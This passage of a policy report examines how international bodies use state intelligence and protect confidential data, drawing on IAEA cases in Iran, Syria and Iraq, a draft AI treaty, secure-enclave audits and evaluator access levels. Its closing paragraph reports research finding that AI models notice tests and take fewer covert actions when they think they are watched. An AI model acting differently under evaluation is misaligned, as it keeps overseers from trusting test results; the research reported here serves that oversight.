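In 2005 the United States began showing the agency documents about Iranian work on high explosives, a uranium compound and a missile warhead. Diplomats called them the "alleged studies". Iran said they were forgeries, and even Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, initially had doubts. Jenkins repeats a claim by the journalist Gareth Porter that German intelligence had obtained the documents from a member of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled group hostile to the Iranian government. Jenkins also points to factual errors in the documents and says Iran never saw them in full,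 but concedes that nobody has proved they were fabricated.

ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, took a firmer view. In November 2011 he told the Board that the information, which by then came from more than ten states and the agency's own enquiries, was credible overall. According to Jenkins, this assessment persuaded the EU to adopt harsh sanctions. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and had carried out some activities afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The Board then closed this inquiry, although Iran still denied having had a weapons programme.

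In April 2018 Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that Israel's secret services had stolen half a ton of nuclear documents from Tehran. Israel shared them with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and by September Netanyahu was accusing it of inaction because it had not asked Iran a single question. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, replied that the agency did not take any information at face value. This was a sensible answer, since an agency that rushed to inspect after every public accusation by a national leader would soon be letting that leader direct its inspections.

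In 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites. Its reports did not mention the archive. Iran replied that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services created no obligation to cooperate. On 19 June the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to grant access. Maslov and Ustinov note that this was the Board's first vote on a safeguards resolution in almost ten years. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and seven states abstained. Iran let the inspectors in during August and September, and they found particles of processed uranium at both sites. In 2019 they had found such particles at a Tehran warehouse that Netanyahu had named publicly.

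The IAEA summed up its findings in a May 2025 report. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency linked some of the undeclared sites to weapons-related work before 2003 but revealed little new information. Iran had still not accounted for all the nuclear material involved. The Jerusalem Post reported that much of the agency's report was based on evidence from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

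The IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* warns that the strikes and Iranian criticism threatened the credibility of the agency's work elsewhere. An inspectorate that accepts intelligence from a state preparing for war may be blamed for the war, even if its conclusions are correct.

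The uranium particles are the strongest evidence in the case because the agency collected them itself. They show that someone had handled undeclared nuclear material at the sites, but not what it was for. To connect the material with weapons, the agency had to rely much more on documents from governments.

### The building that Israel bombed in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its intelligence about the site in April 2008, including photographs that it said showed a nearly complete reactor built with North Korean help. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, criticised the United States for waiting so long and Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could examine it.

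Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. Although the site had been cleared, their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely, and refused further visits to the site. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with several abstentions, but the Security Council took no action. In 2025 the agency reported uranium particles from one of three other places it suspected were linked to the reactor.

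If the agency had received the photographs in the summer of 2007, it could have asked to see the building while it was still standing. Syria might have refused, but that too would have been informative. Instead, the agency spent more than three years investigating a cleared site.

| Case | What intelligence added | What inspectors found | What stayed disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | The location of two disguised waste sites | Plutonium samples that contradicted the declaration | The amount of undeclared plutonium |
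| Iran, from 2005 | Documents about weapons work and clues to undeclared sites | Uranium particles at undeclared sites | The authenticity of some documents, and what the material was for |
| Syria, from 2008 | Photographs of the building before the attack | Uranium particles on the cleared site | Syria's claim that the building was not a reactor |

### What Russia and Iran object to

In 2014 Russia's representative to the agency, Grigory Berdennikov, objected that member states were expected to trust the staff's choice of information without knowing where it came from. He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information it had not collected itself and to defend it in an open discussion at the Board. Maslov and Ustinov support a similar rule, particularly for formal conclusions about a state. Western governments consider this micromanagement. The agency says its specialists examine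 such information critically and never rely on an unchecked report.

The agency has rejected some reports, which suggests that its checks have some value. But outsiders who see neither the evidence nor its source cannot tell how good the checks are. Russia also has its own interests here, since it has close ties with Iran and had them with the Syrian government of the time, but this does not make its argument wrong.

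Iran complains that it had to answer accusations without seeing the full evidence. The agency replies that it always contacts the accused state first. However, a question about an alleged experiment is much less useful to the accused than the document describing it, in which Iran could have pointed out any wrong name, impossible date or forged signature. An innocent state, though, can often answer by opening the site, which helps the inspectors more than an argument over paperwork.

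Critics also object that intelligence is selective. The few countries with spy satellites and large foreign intelligence services investigate their opponents more than their friends. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, argued in 2012 that the United States wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" as a way into developing countries' security affairs. Officials from an unnamed country critical of Iran had just leaked a graph of nuclear calculations to the Associated Press to support their case against Iran's programme. Hibbs thinks the agency had probably already examined the graph and debated internally whether it was genuine.

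The agency's promise to treat similar states consistently does not prevent bias in which intelligence states choose to share. If it receives ten tips about Iran and none about an American ally, it can assess all ten fairly and still investigate only Iran. An AI body would face the same problem, probably more severely, because the countries with the best intelligence services would include those with the most important AI companies.

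Rauf and Kelley recommend a more open procedure, like those in the chemical weapons and nuclear-test treaties. The accusing state would present its evidence to an executive council, and the accused state would reply. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council can stop an inspection that a member has requested, while under the nuclear-test treaty an inspection needs the council's approval. An open hearing would be fairer to the accused. But no member requested an inspection of this kind in at least the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, which took effect in 1997. Governments seem to dislike making formal accusations that they might have to prove.

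A reasonable compromise would let the agency use secret intelligence to decide where to look, but require it to base its formal conclusions on evidence it can show the accused state. The plutonium samples from North Korea would have met this standard, but the agency's conclusions about Iranian work on warheads would have met it only partly.

### Two failures in Iraq

From 1991 to 1998 the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Because Iraqi officials often moved evidence shortly before an inspection, the inspectors wanted to listen to their communications. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it borrowed equipment and specialists from member states.

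In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used this work to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, and American officials acknowledged that intelligence officers had served under cover on inspection teams. *The Washington Post* later reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the UN's monitoring system without telling UNSCOM's leaders. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, usually to justify obstruction, and these disclosures gave it evidence. The inspectors had left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and no UN weapons inspectors returned to search for banned weapons for almost four years.

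The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission led by Blix, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Blix wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. Rauf and Kelley similarly argue that the IAEA must not become a "feedback loop" through which intelligence agencies learn whether their information was right. Some feedback is hard to avoid, because a government that suggests a site can later read what the inspectors found there, but a body can refuse to pass on raw data.

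The other failure came when inspectors returned in November 2002. The United States and Britain were confident that Iraq had revived its banned weapons programmes, and they gave the inspectors some of their evidence, including documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. When the IAEA finally received these documents in February 2003, its staff soon established that they were forgeries, partly because one letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years before. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that 218 inspections at 141 sites had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

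The invasion began 13 days later. American-led investigators then searched Iraq for more than a year and found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no restarted nuclear programme. Hibbs recalls that the Nobel committee awarded ElBaradei and the agency the 2005 Peace Prize partly for his judgement on Iraq.

One of the most influential claims, about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, came mainly from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He had applied for asylum in Germany and told his story to German intelligence. American officials who relied on it had not questioned him themselves. The claim then appeared in reports by several governments, which made it look better supported than it was. In 2011 the engineer admitted that he had made it up.

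The inspectors did their job well in 2003. They tested the intelligence they received, rejected the forgeries and reported in public. But they could not prove that Iraq had no hidden weapons, so governments that wanted a war could treat the inspectors' doubts as a sign that they had not looked hard enough. An AI body might face the same problem if a powerful state had already made up its mind about a rival's secret project.

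### Why states withhold intelligence that would help

A government that wants to expose a violation may still keep quiet, because revealing what it knows could show the accused state how it found out. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the "disclosure dilemma" in their 2019 article of that name. For example, quoting a telephone call shows that someone is listening, and citing an internal document narrows the suspects to the few employees who could have copied it. The accused state can then change its phones or arrest the source, and the government loses future intelligence.

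The problem would be especially serious with AI. Suppose an intelligence agency had broken into a foreign developer's network and copied the scheduler record of a forbidden training run. The record would be excellent evidence, but as soon as inspectors asked about that job by name, the developer would know someone had access to its scheduler and would start looking for the intruder.

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can ease the dilemma by keeping the intelligence confidential and acting on it. The informing state tells a few trusted officials, who use the tip to choose a site or a question and then look for evidence they can collect openly. If a satellite image leads inspectors to a building where they find uranium, the agency can publish the laboratory result and keep the image secret. This differs from the usual view that international organisations build trust by making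 more information public.

To test their theory, Carnegie and Carson gathered data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. This fits the theory, but the agency improved its secrecy at about the same time as the Cold War ended, Iraq's hidden programme caused alarm, and the Board confirmed wider inspection rights. Any of these could also have encouraged sharing or discouraged new facilities. Intelligence sharing is also mostly secret, so researchers can count only the disclosures that became known.

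Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that confidentiality gives well-informed states subtle influence, because these states can direct an inspectorate's attention to their opponents without having to defend the accusation in public. This is essentially the Russian complaint. Confidentiality therefore brings in more intelligence but also makes it harder for other members to trust the result.

Secrecy can also make intelligence harder to assess. Ramsey's *IAEA Reliance on Third-Party Data Could Compromise Political Credibility* cites a report in *The Guardian* that the agency had reduced the number of people who handled its most sensitive material. It had apparently also barred Persian speakers from its safeguards department, which had Iranian documents to analyse. If that is accurate, the agency made leaks less likely by excluding some of the people best able to notice suspicious phrasing in a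 forgery.

### How much a second report adds

An international body should care a lot about where intelligence comes from, because most of the sites an agency reports may be innocent. If 50 of 1,000 sites hide a violation, an agency that reports 80% of the guilty sites and mistakenly reports 10% of the innocent ones will report 40 guilty sites and 95 innocent ones. About 30% of the reported sites (40 of 135) would then be guilty.

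This is surprisingly low for a source that sounds fairly reliable. Innocent sites outnumber guilty ones by so much that even a modest error rate produces more false reports than true ones. A single report of this quality is a good reason to ask questions but not to impose sanctions.

If another country's intelligence agency independently examined these 135 sites with the same accuracy, it would report 32 of the 40 guilty ones and about 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones. About 77% of the sites that both agencies reported (32 of 41.5) would be guilty.

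The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after a report = odds before × (chance of a report if guilty ÷ chance of a report if innocent)

The odds begin at 5 to 95, or 0.053. Each independent report multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. After one report the odds are 0.42, a probability of 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or 30%. After two they are 3.37, a probability of 77%.

If the second agency merely repeats what the first one told it, its report would have appeared whether or not the site was guilty, so the odds are multiplied by 1 and the probability stays at 30%. Each government that passed on Curveball's story added almost no evidence, however confident its analysts sounded. A body that does not know where two reports came from has to allow for a shared source. If there is an even chance that the second report is a copy, the probability rises only to about 41%.

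Sharing reports selectively can be just as misleading. Suppose a government has ten independent sources of this quality and passes on one incriminating report if any of them produces one. At an innocent site, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one source is wrong. At a guilty site, the government will almost certainly have a report to pass on. Receiving one therefore raises the probability of guilt only from 5% to between 7% and 8%. The body might think it had received a strong tip because it didn't know that the other nine sources had seen nothing.

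The body's own inspection can be far more informative. If samples reveal traces at 90% of sites with a violation and 1% of sites without one, a positive sample raises the probability of a violation from 30% to about 97%, and a negative sample lowers it to about 4%.

| Evidence about a site | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Before any report | 5% |
| One report, selected from ten sources | 7–8% |
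| One ordinary report | 30% |
| Two reports from the same source | 30% |
| Two reports, with an even chance that the second is a copy | 41% |
| Two independent reports | 77% |
| One ordinary report and a positive sample | 97% |
| One ordinary report and a negative sample | 4% |

All the error rates here are invented, and intelligence agencies rarely know their own. The starting figure is also debatable. If only 1% of sites were guilty, two independent reports would raise the probability of guilt to only 39%. Even without exact figures, the body can ask an informing state whether its report comes from a person, a document or a sensor, whether another government supplied it, and whether the state has any contrary information. A state could often answer without naming its source, though the body would have to trust the answers.

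### The intelligence rules in a draft AI treaty

The most detailed proposal for using national intelligence in AI oversight comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty that would ban large training runs and require most AI chips to be in monitored data centres. The treaty's Executive Council would initially have only the United States and China as members, though other states could join it later.

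Under Article X, states would use their own intelligence agencies to look for violations. They would promise not to interfere with one another's lawful satellites and other national technical means, and not to hide things from them. A technical body would have an "information consolidation" division to receive what states found, along with declarations and whistleblower tips, but no state would have to share its intelligence. Scher and colleagues think giving the technical body a sufficiently capable intelligence service of its own would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states would have strong reasons to watch for a danger to everyone.

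Article XI would let any member raise a concern with another. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain, compared with ten days for an explanation under the chemical weapons treaty. These deadlines would prevent years of unanswered letters and give the accused an early chance to reply. But the article does not require the accuser to show its evidence, so an accused state could complain, as Iran did, that it had to answer documents it could not fully see.

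The council could order a challenge inspection if there was credible information about dangerous AI activity. The accused state would have to grant access within 24 hours, and no member would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, which should make it harder to use the team as cover for spies. But a state with something to hide could delay the inspection by withholding approval, unless both sides had already agreed on a long list of acceptable inspectors.

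The council's two members, the United States and China, would both have to agree before it could order an inspection. Either could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own sites or those of its friends. China voted against the IAEA's 2020 resolution on Iran, which passed because it needed only a majority. Under the draft treaty, China's opposition would have prevented the inspection. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty must reflect the importance of the two leading AI powers. That is realistic, but under this rule intelligence would have the least effect in the two countries where a secret project would probably be most dangerous.

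The draft would also require the technical body to pass everything it received or produced to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on checking compliance for themselves. That is probably true, and the rule makes sense for declarations and the readings of monitoring equipment, but it is a bad rule for intelligence. If Japan told the technical body about a hidden data centre in China, the body would have to forward Japan's report to Beijing. It would have to do the same with an American tip, so American agencies would have little reason to provide one.

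This conflicts with another clause, which requires the technical body to protect states' secrets and whistleblowers' identities. In their notes on interviews with researchers, Scher and colleagues mention originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. Applying this rule to all intelligence and whistleblower reports would remove most of the conflict. The draft should also limit what inspectors pass on about matters unrelated to the treaty, since governments still remember how the United States used UNSCOM. It already does so for challenge inspections, but the duty to forward everything could undermine that limit.

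Giving American and Chinese analysts the same data would make their conclusions less independent. Both might conclude that a site was harmless because they had used the same faulty power meter. Their agreement would still be reassuring, since one of them would probably have liked to find a violation, but the international body should not count it as two separate pieces of evidence.

Whistleblowers could provide the independent report that the body needs. The draft would protect them from punishment, void contracts that forbid them to speak, and offer asylum to them and their families. An engineer who fears her employer is breaking the treaty might then take a risk that no intelligence agency could persuade her to take. But asylum can also reward a convincing false story, as it did with Curveball. The draft protects only people who act in good faith and have credible information. The technical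 body would have to interview them itself rather than rely on a government's summary.

The delay before a challenge inspection would be a greater problem for AI than it was for nuclear material. Syria had months to clear its site, and inspectors still found uranium. A developer could delete a model and its training logs within 24 hours. The draft would let officials watch the site during the delay and search people and vehicles that left. This might stop someone from removing the chips, but it would not stop an employee inside from erasing the files. The treaty should also require an outside party to hold copies or hashes of the logs before any accusation is made, so that inspectors could at least tell that something was missing.

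## How shared secrets and personal data are protected

A developer's logs can leak from an outside party that keeps copies, which gives developers a reason to refuse to share them. Others who supply information to an international body have similar worries. An accused state worries instead that the body will keep the evidence against it so secret that no one can respond to it.

Developers worry most about a model's weights, because a thief who copies them gets a working model without paying to train it. Logs are less valuable but still sensitive, because a competitor could train its own model on the raw reasoning in transcripts and learn from training logs which methods worked. Intelligence agencies worry about exposing their sources.

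Users worry that strangers will read their conversations. In a copyright case in New York, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. An international body could avoid most of this problem by not requesting customers' conversations. It rarely needs them to answer questions about training runs, chip use or an agent's escape during a test.

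### Legal protections

Intelligence agencies usually share reports under originator control. The recipient can read a report and use it internally, but must ask the supplier before quoting it or showing it to anyone else. The restriction also covers anything based on the report. If an analyst combines a Japanese satellite reading and an American intercept in one memo, both governments have to agree before the analyst's office can share the memo.

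Agencies share more when they keep control over how their information is used. But the international body may then learn of a violation and be unable to act on it. It can reduce this problem by agreeing with the agency in advance on how it may use a report. For example, they might agree that the body can use the report to choose a site to inspect but can't cite it.

Inside the body, a document's classification label determines how staff must store and send it. Under the need-to-know rule, an employee may see a document only if she has a high enough clearance and needs it for her work. This limits what one careless or disloyal person can reveal, but it also means fewer people can notice a mistake.

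Employees promise to keep secrets and face discipline if they leak them. But international officials usually have immunity for their official acts, so a national court can punish a leak only if the head of the organisation waives that immunity. Dismissal may not deter an engineer who could earn far more by taking a training method to a competitor. A ban on working for developers for a year or two after leaving would help, though it would make good engineers harder to recruit.

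The body also has to limit what it uses the information for and how long it keeps it. A company might let safety inspectors see its chip purchases but object if they pass the figures to tax or trade officials. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to request only data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. This is sensible for personal data, but the body may need other records for longer, since an inspector may discover in 2029 that a declaration from 2026 was false. The body could delete the records and keep their hashes, while the developer keeps the originals, so that inspectors can later check that the originals haven't been changed. If a record is short and predictable, such as a chip count, someone could recover it by hashing every likely number, so the developer should attach a long random number to the record before hashing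 it.

Nuclear inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors and EU regulators work under rather different rules:

| | IAEA safeguards agreements | Confidentiality Annex of the chemical weapons treaty | Article 78 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Nearly everything the agency collects under the agreement | Whatever the supplying state marks, at one of three levels | Trade secrets, source code, security matters and investigations |
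| Who may see it | Staff who need it, and the Board as far as necessary | Member states routinely receive declarations, and staff see the rest if they need it | The Commission, national regulators and approved foreign regulators |
| What follows a breach | Discipline under rules that the Board approves | An investigation by the Director-General, who may waive immunity | Staff discipline, and companies can sue the EU for damages |

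The chemical weapons organisation circulates declarations so that its members can compare them with what they know. An AI body that did the same would send American chip counts to China and Chinese chip counts to the United States. The two countries might accept sharing these counts with each other, but probably not with 190 other governments. For detailed records, an AI body would do better to follow the nuclear rules and tell all its members only the main conclusions.

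The chemical treaty also states that the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. A company that lost a valuable model through such a leak would find that hard to accept. In the EU, it could at least ask a court for compensation.

### When confidentiality failed

In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the European Commission documents about the company's unfair trading practices. Officials did not publish anything or name Adams, but they later gave Roche copies of some of the documents, which helped the company identify him. Swiss police arrested Adams, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission responsible for half of the damage, because Adams had also been careless.

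An inspected state can also spy on the inspectors. In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare its answers to the agency. In 2025 the agency said that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught and expelled four Russian intelligence officers who were outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

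The following year, internal documents about an alleged chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. The organisation's investigators found that two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules, but it had little power to punish them because both had already left. Russia used the documents to dispute the organisation's findings. Confidentiality rules can also hide an organisation's mistakes, and defenders of the two men said the documents showed managers ignoring dissent.

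Regulators have also had companies' secrets stolen. Hackers took documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from the European Medicines Agency in December 2020 and published some of them the next month. According to the agency, the hackers altered some of the text before publishing it.

In the best-known AI case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not recall the copies. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, blame the leak on human error, technical error and inadequate protection.

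Courts and employers can punish people after a leak, but they cannot make the information secret again. An international body should therefore prefer arrangements that let it hold less confidential information.

### Summaries, reading rooms and managed access

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps its records and the body receives a summary written by someone else. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an especially short version, in which a company only confirms or denies a statement about its internal tests. OpenAI once assured METR in this way that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such an answer reveals very little, but METR had to trust that it was true.

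Even a table of numbers can identify someone. Suppose a developer reports each month how many people in each country its software flagged for seeking help with a nerve agent. If the figure for a small country rises from zero to one just after the police question a chemist there, readers may guess who it was. The developer can prevent this by adding a random error to each count, a method called differential privacy. Adding or removing one person's data can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. For a simple count, this requires random errors with an average size of 1/ε.

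With ε = 0.5, the factor is 1.65 and the average error is 2. An error of 2 hardly matters for a count of 4,000 but makes a count of 3 almost useless. The protection also weakens with each report, and over 12 monthly reports the factor could reach e⁶, or about 400. Differential privacy therefore works well for general statistics about use but badly for the rare, serious events that an overseer most wants to know about.

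In a reading room, visitors see the original records on the developer's premises, usually on its computers, and leave with notes that the developer has checked. METR and Redwood worked roughly this way at OpenAI, which also redacted what they published. The IAEA's standard agreement similarly lets a state ask inspectors to study particularly sensitive drawings of a nuclear plant on the state's premises, so that the drawings don't have to be sent to Vienna, as long as they remain available for another look.

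Visitors who read a developer's files this way can learn a great deal and take that knowledge with them, which matters if they also work for its competitors. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, escorts, and records of which files each visitor opened. Those records may worry an international body, because the developer can use them to work out what inspectors suspect. To hide this, the inspectors could also open many unrelated files or, better, read copies on a computer that stays on the premises but that only the international body controls.

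Managed access applies similar limits to physical inspections. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to substances the treaty covers. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to chemical weapons. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, also allows managed access, but the limits must not prevent the agency from reaching a credible conclusion.

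Under managed access, the operator of an AI data centre could cover screens and cooling equipment while inspectors counted chips in racks they had picked at random. The inspectors would still see the building's layout and perhaps which chips the company preferred. The main difficulty is that nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, whereas a chemical test can detect a banned substance in a sealed tank. Managed access can confirm how much hardware a site has, but to learn what the hardware is computing, the body needs records or one of the computer-based methods described below.

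### Secure enclaves and the AVERI pilot

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading its contents. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Outsiders can check which program the enclave is running before they send it data, a process called attestation.

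An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that owns the computer. An audit has to protect two customers from each other, because the developer wants to hide its model and the evaluator wants to hide its questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a solution that uses PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. One side starts the enclave, and both check what it is running. The side that started it can switch it off but has no other special rights.
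2. If necessary, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that works with it.
3. Both upload their real material and code, blacking out any parts of the code that are trade secrets.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. The software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whomever they have agreed on.

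The fourth step works because even a secret program consists of ordinary operations such as adding and multiplying. An evaluator can accept code she cannot read if she knows it cannot send her questions to the developer.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried this with Google in the summer of 2026. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had launched the non-profit in January. In a framework with 47 co-authors, Brundage (2026) had argued that credible audits need deep but secure access to information that companies don't publish. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small model that Singapore's institute also tested, and questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry group, keeps for its AILuminate safety test, and nobody had shown them to a model before.

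The test ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI could not see the weights and that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself. It gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score became public, according to MINT Lab. The pilot is evidence that the procedure works, but it did not show outsiders how safe the model is.

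The later trial is still an advance because both sides had something to protect. In the earlier trial, in 2024, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five public questions.

The protection was incomplete. Google's model relied on some of the company's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so nobody could check all of the code against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm exactly what it contained. AVERI therefore had to trust Google for some of what the enclave was supposed to verify. That is reasonable for a test that Google had agreed to and had little reason to sabotage, but inspectors from a rival state would need much stronger guarantees.

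Speed is less of a problem. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead, though they did not measure it in the pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that changes to software and settings can remove most of the slowdown on newer chips. Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. The largest models would need many connected chips, a setup the pilot did not test.

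Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, consider the method particularly useful for tests of hacking ability and tests by governments. An international body could also use it to search a developer's logs, for example for the name of a forbidden training job that an intelligence agency had reported. The body would upload the name to an enclave, the developer would upload its scheduler log, and the enclave would reveal only whether the log contained that name. The agency's source would be safer because the developer would not learn which name the body was looking for.

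The two sides would have to limit the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one entry among a million, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million, and an inspector who asked enough questions could copy the entire log. The enclave also can't detect from the log alone whether the developer left the job out before uploading it, so it should first compare the log with the hashes the developer submitted earlier.

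### Proofs that reveal only an answer

Nuclear experts looked for ways to reveal an answer without revealing the data behind it long before enclaves existed. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. Inspectors would learn whether the contents met agreed criteria but not how the weapon part was designed. The host had to be sure the device recorded nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure the host had not rigged it. The governments never put the equipment into service.

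Mathematics can replace some of this trust. Take the training run that a developer splits over four sites. The developer wants to keep each site's share secret, while the body needs the total. For each site, the developer publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

C = g^x · h^r

Here x is the site's amount of computing, r is a random number that hides it, and g and h are public values in a kind of arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse. Multiplying the four commitments adds the hidden numbers:

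C₁ · C₂ · C₃ · C₄ = g^(x₁+x₂+x₃+x₄) · h^(r₁+r₂+r₃+r₄)

The developer then reveals only the two sums, and the body checks that they fit. The body learns that the sites together used 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but not how many each site used. With a technique called a range proof, the developer of a smaller run could show that its total was below the EU's threshold without revealing the total. These calculations take a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

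The mathematics can't show that the developer put true numbers into the envelopes, so someone still has to check them against meters or chips. Proving facts about a large model's calculations is still far too slow, and Charnock and colleagues expect both enclaves and proofs to need more work before companies can rely on them at scale. It may be easier to prove which version of a model is running while keeping its weights secret, which is feasible with current methods according to the summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*. An authority could then confirm that customers were using the same version that evaluators had tested. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used enclaves to build a prototype for a similar purpose.

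| Arrangement | What the body learns | What can leak | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | An answer that someone else has written | Little, apart from small numbers that identify people | In routine use |
| Reading room | What the original records contain | Whatever readers remember or write down | In use at some American developers |
| Managed access | Physical facts, such as the number of chips | The layout and choice of equipment | Established in nuclear inspections, no agreed procedure for AI |
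| Secure enclave | The result of an agreed analysis | Data sent out by unchecked code, or copied through repeated questions | Pilot on one chip |
| Proof | One fact, such as a total | Almost nothing else | Ready for sums, too slow for large models |

### How deep the access should go

Developers and evaluators often disagree about access partly because they mean different things by it. Charnock and colleagues therefore divide it into access to the model, information about it and time to study it, and combine these into three levels. At the first level, evaluators can ask the model questions and read basic documents. At the second, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train it further on their own data. At the third, they can examine all its internal states and read detailed records of how the company built and tested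 it.

The time evaluators get matters as much as the depth of their access. An evaluator with full access for five days might learn less than one with modest access for a month. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Hurel and colleagues compared kinds of access with the harm each could make possible. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on 39 experts and three workshops in late 2025. They rated each combination as a low, medium or high risk. The high ratings were:

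| What an evaluator can do | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Ask the model questions | Getting around its safety controls |
| Read its weights and internal states | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Change the model | Tampering, getting around or removing safety controls, use in attacks, access that continues after the agreement ends |
| See its settings | None |
| See training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental exposure |
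| See test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Use the tools connected to the model | Access that continues after the agreement ends |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Stolen passwords or keys, access that continues after the agreement ends |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, which covered independent evaluators, not regulators. Even so, the table is reassuring for an international body, which would mostly need test results, incident files and information about chips, and would have little reason to change a model or take away a copy of its weights. Its main risks would be accidents and stolen passwords, which it could reduce with ordinary measures such as security keys and accounts that expire automatically.

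Evaluators who test for deception have a stronger case for deep access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In one experiment, researchers deleted the parts of OpenAI o3's reasoning that mentioned a test, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models may also notice a test without writing it down. Anthropic found unspoken signs of this in Mythos Preview 6.5% of the time and open mentions 0.8% of the time.

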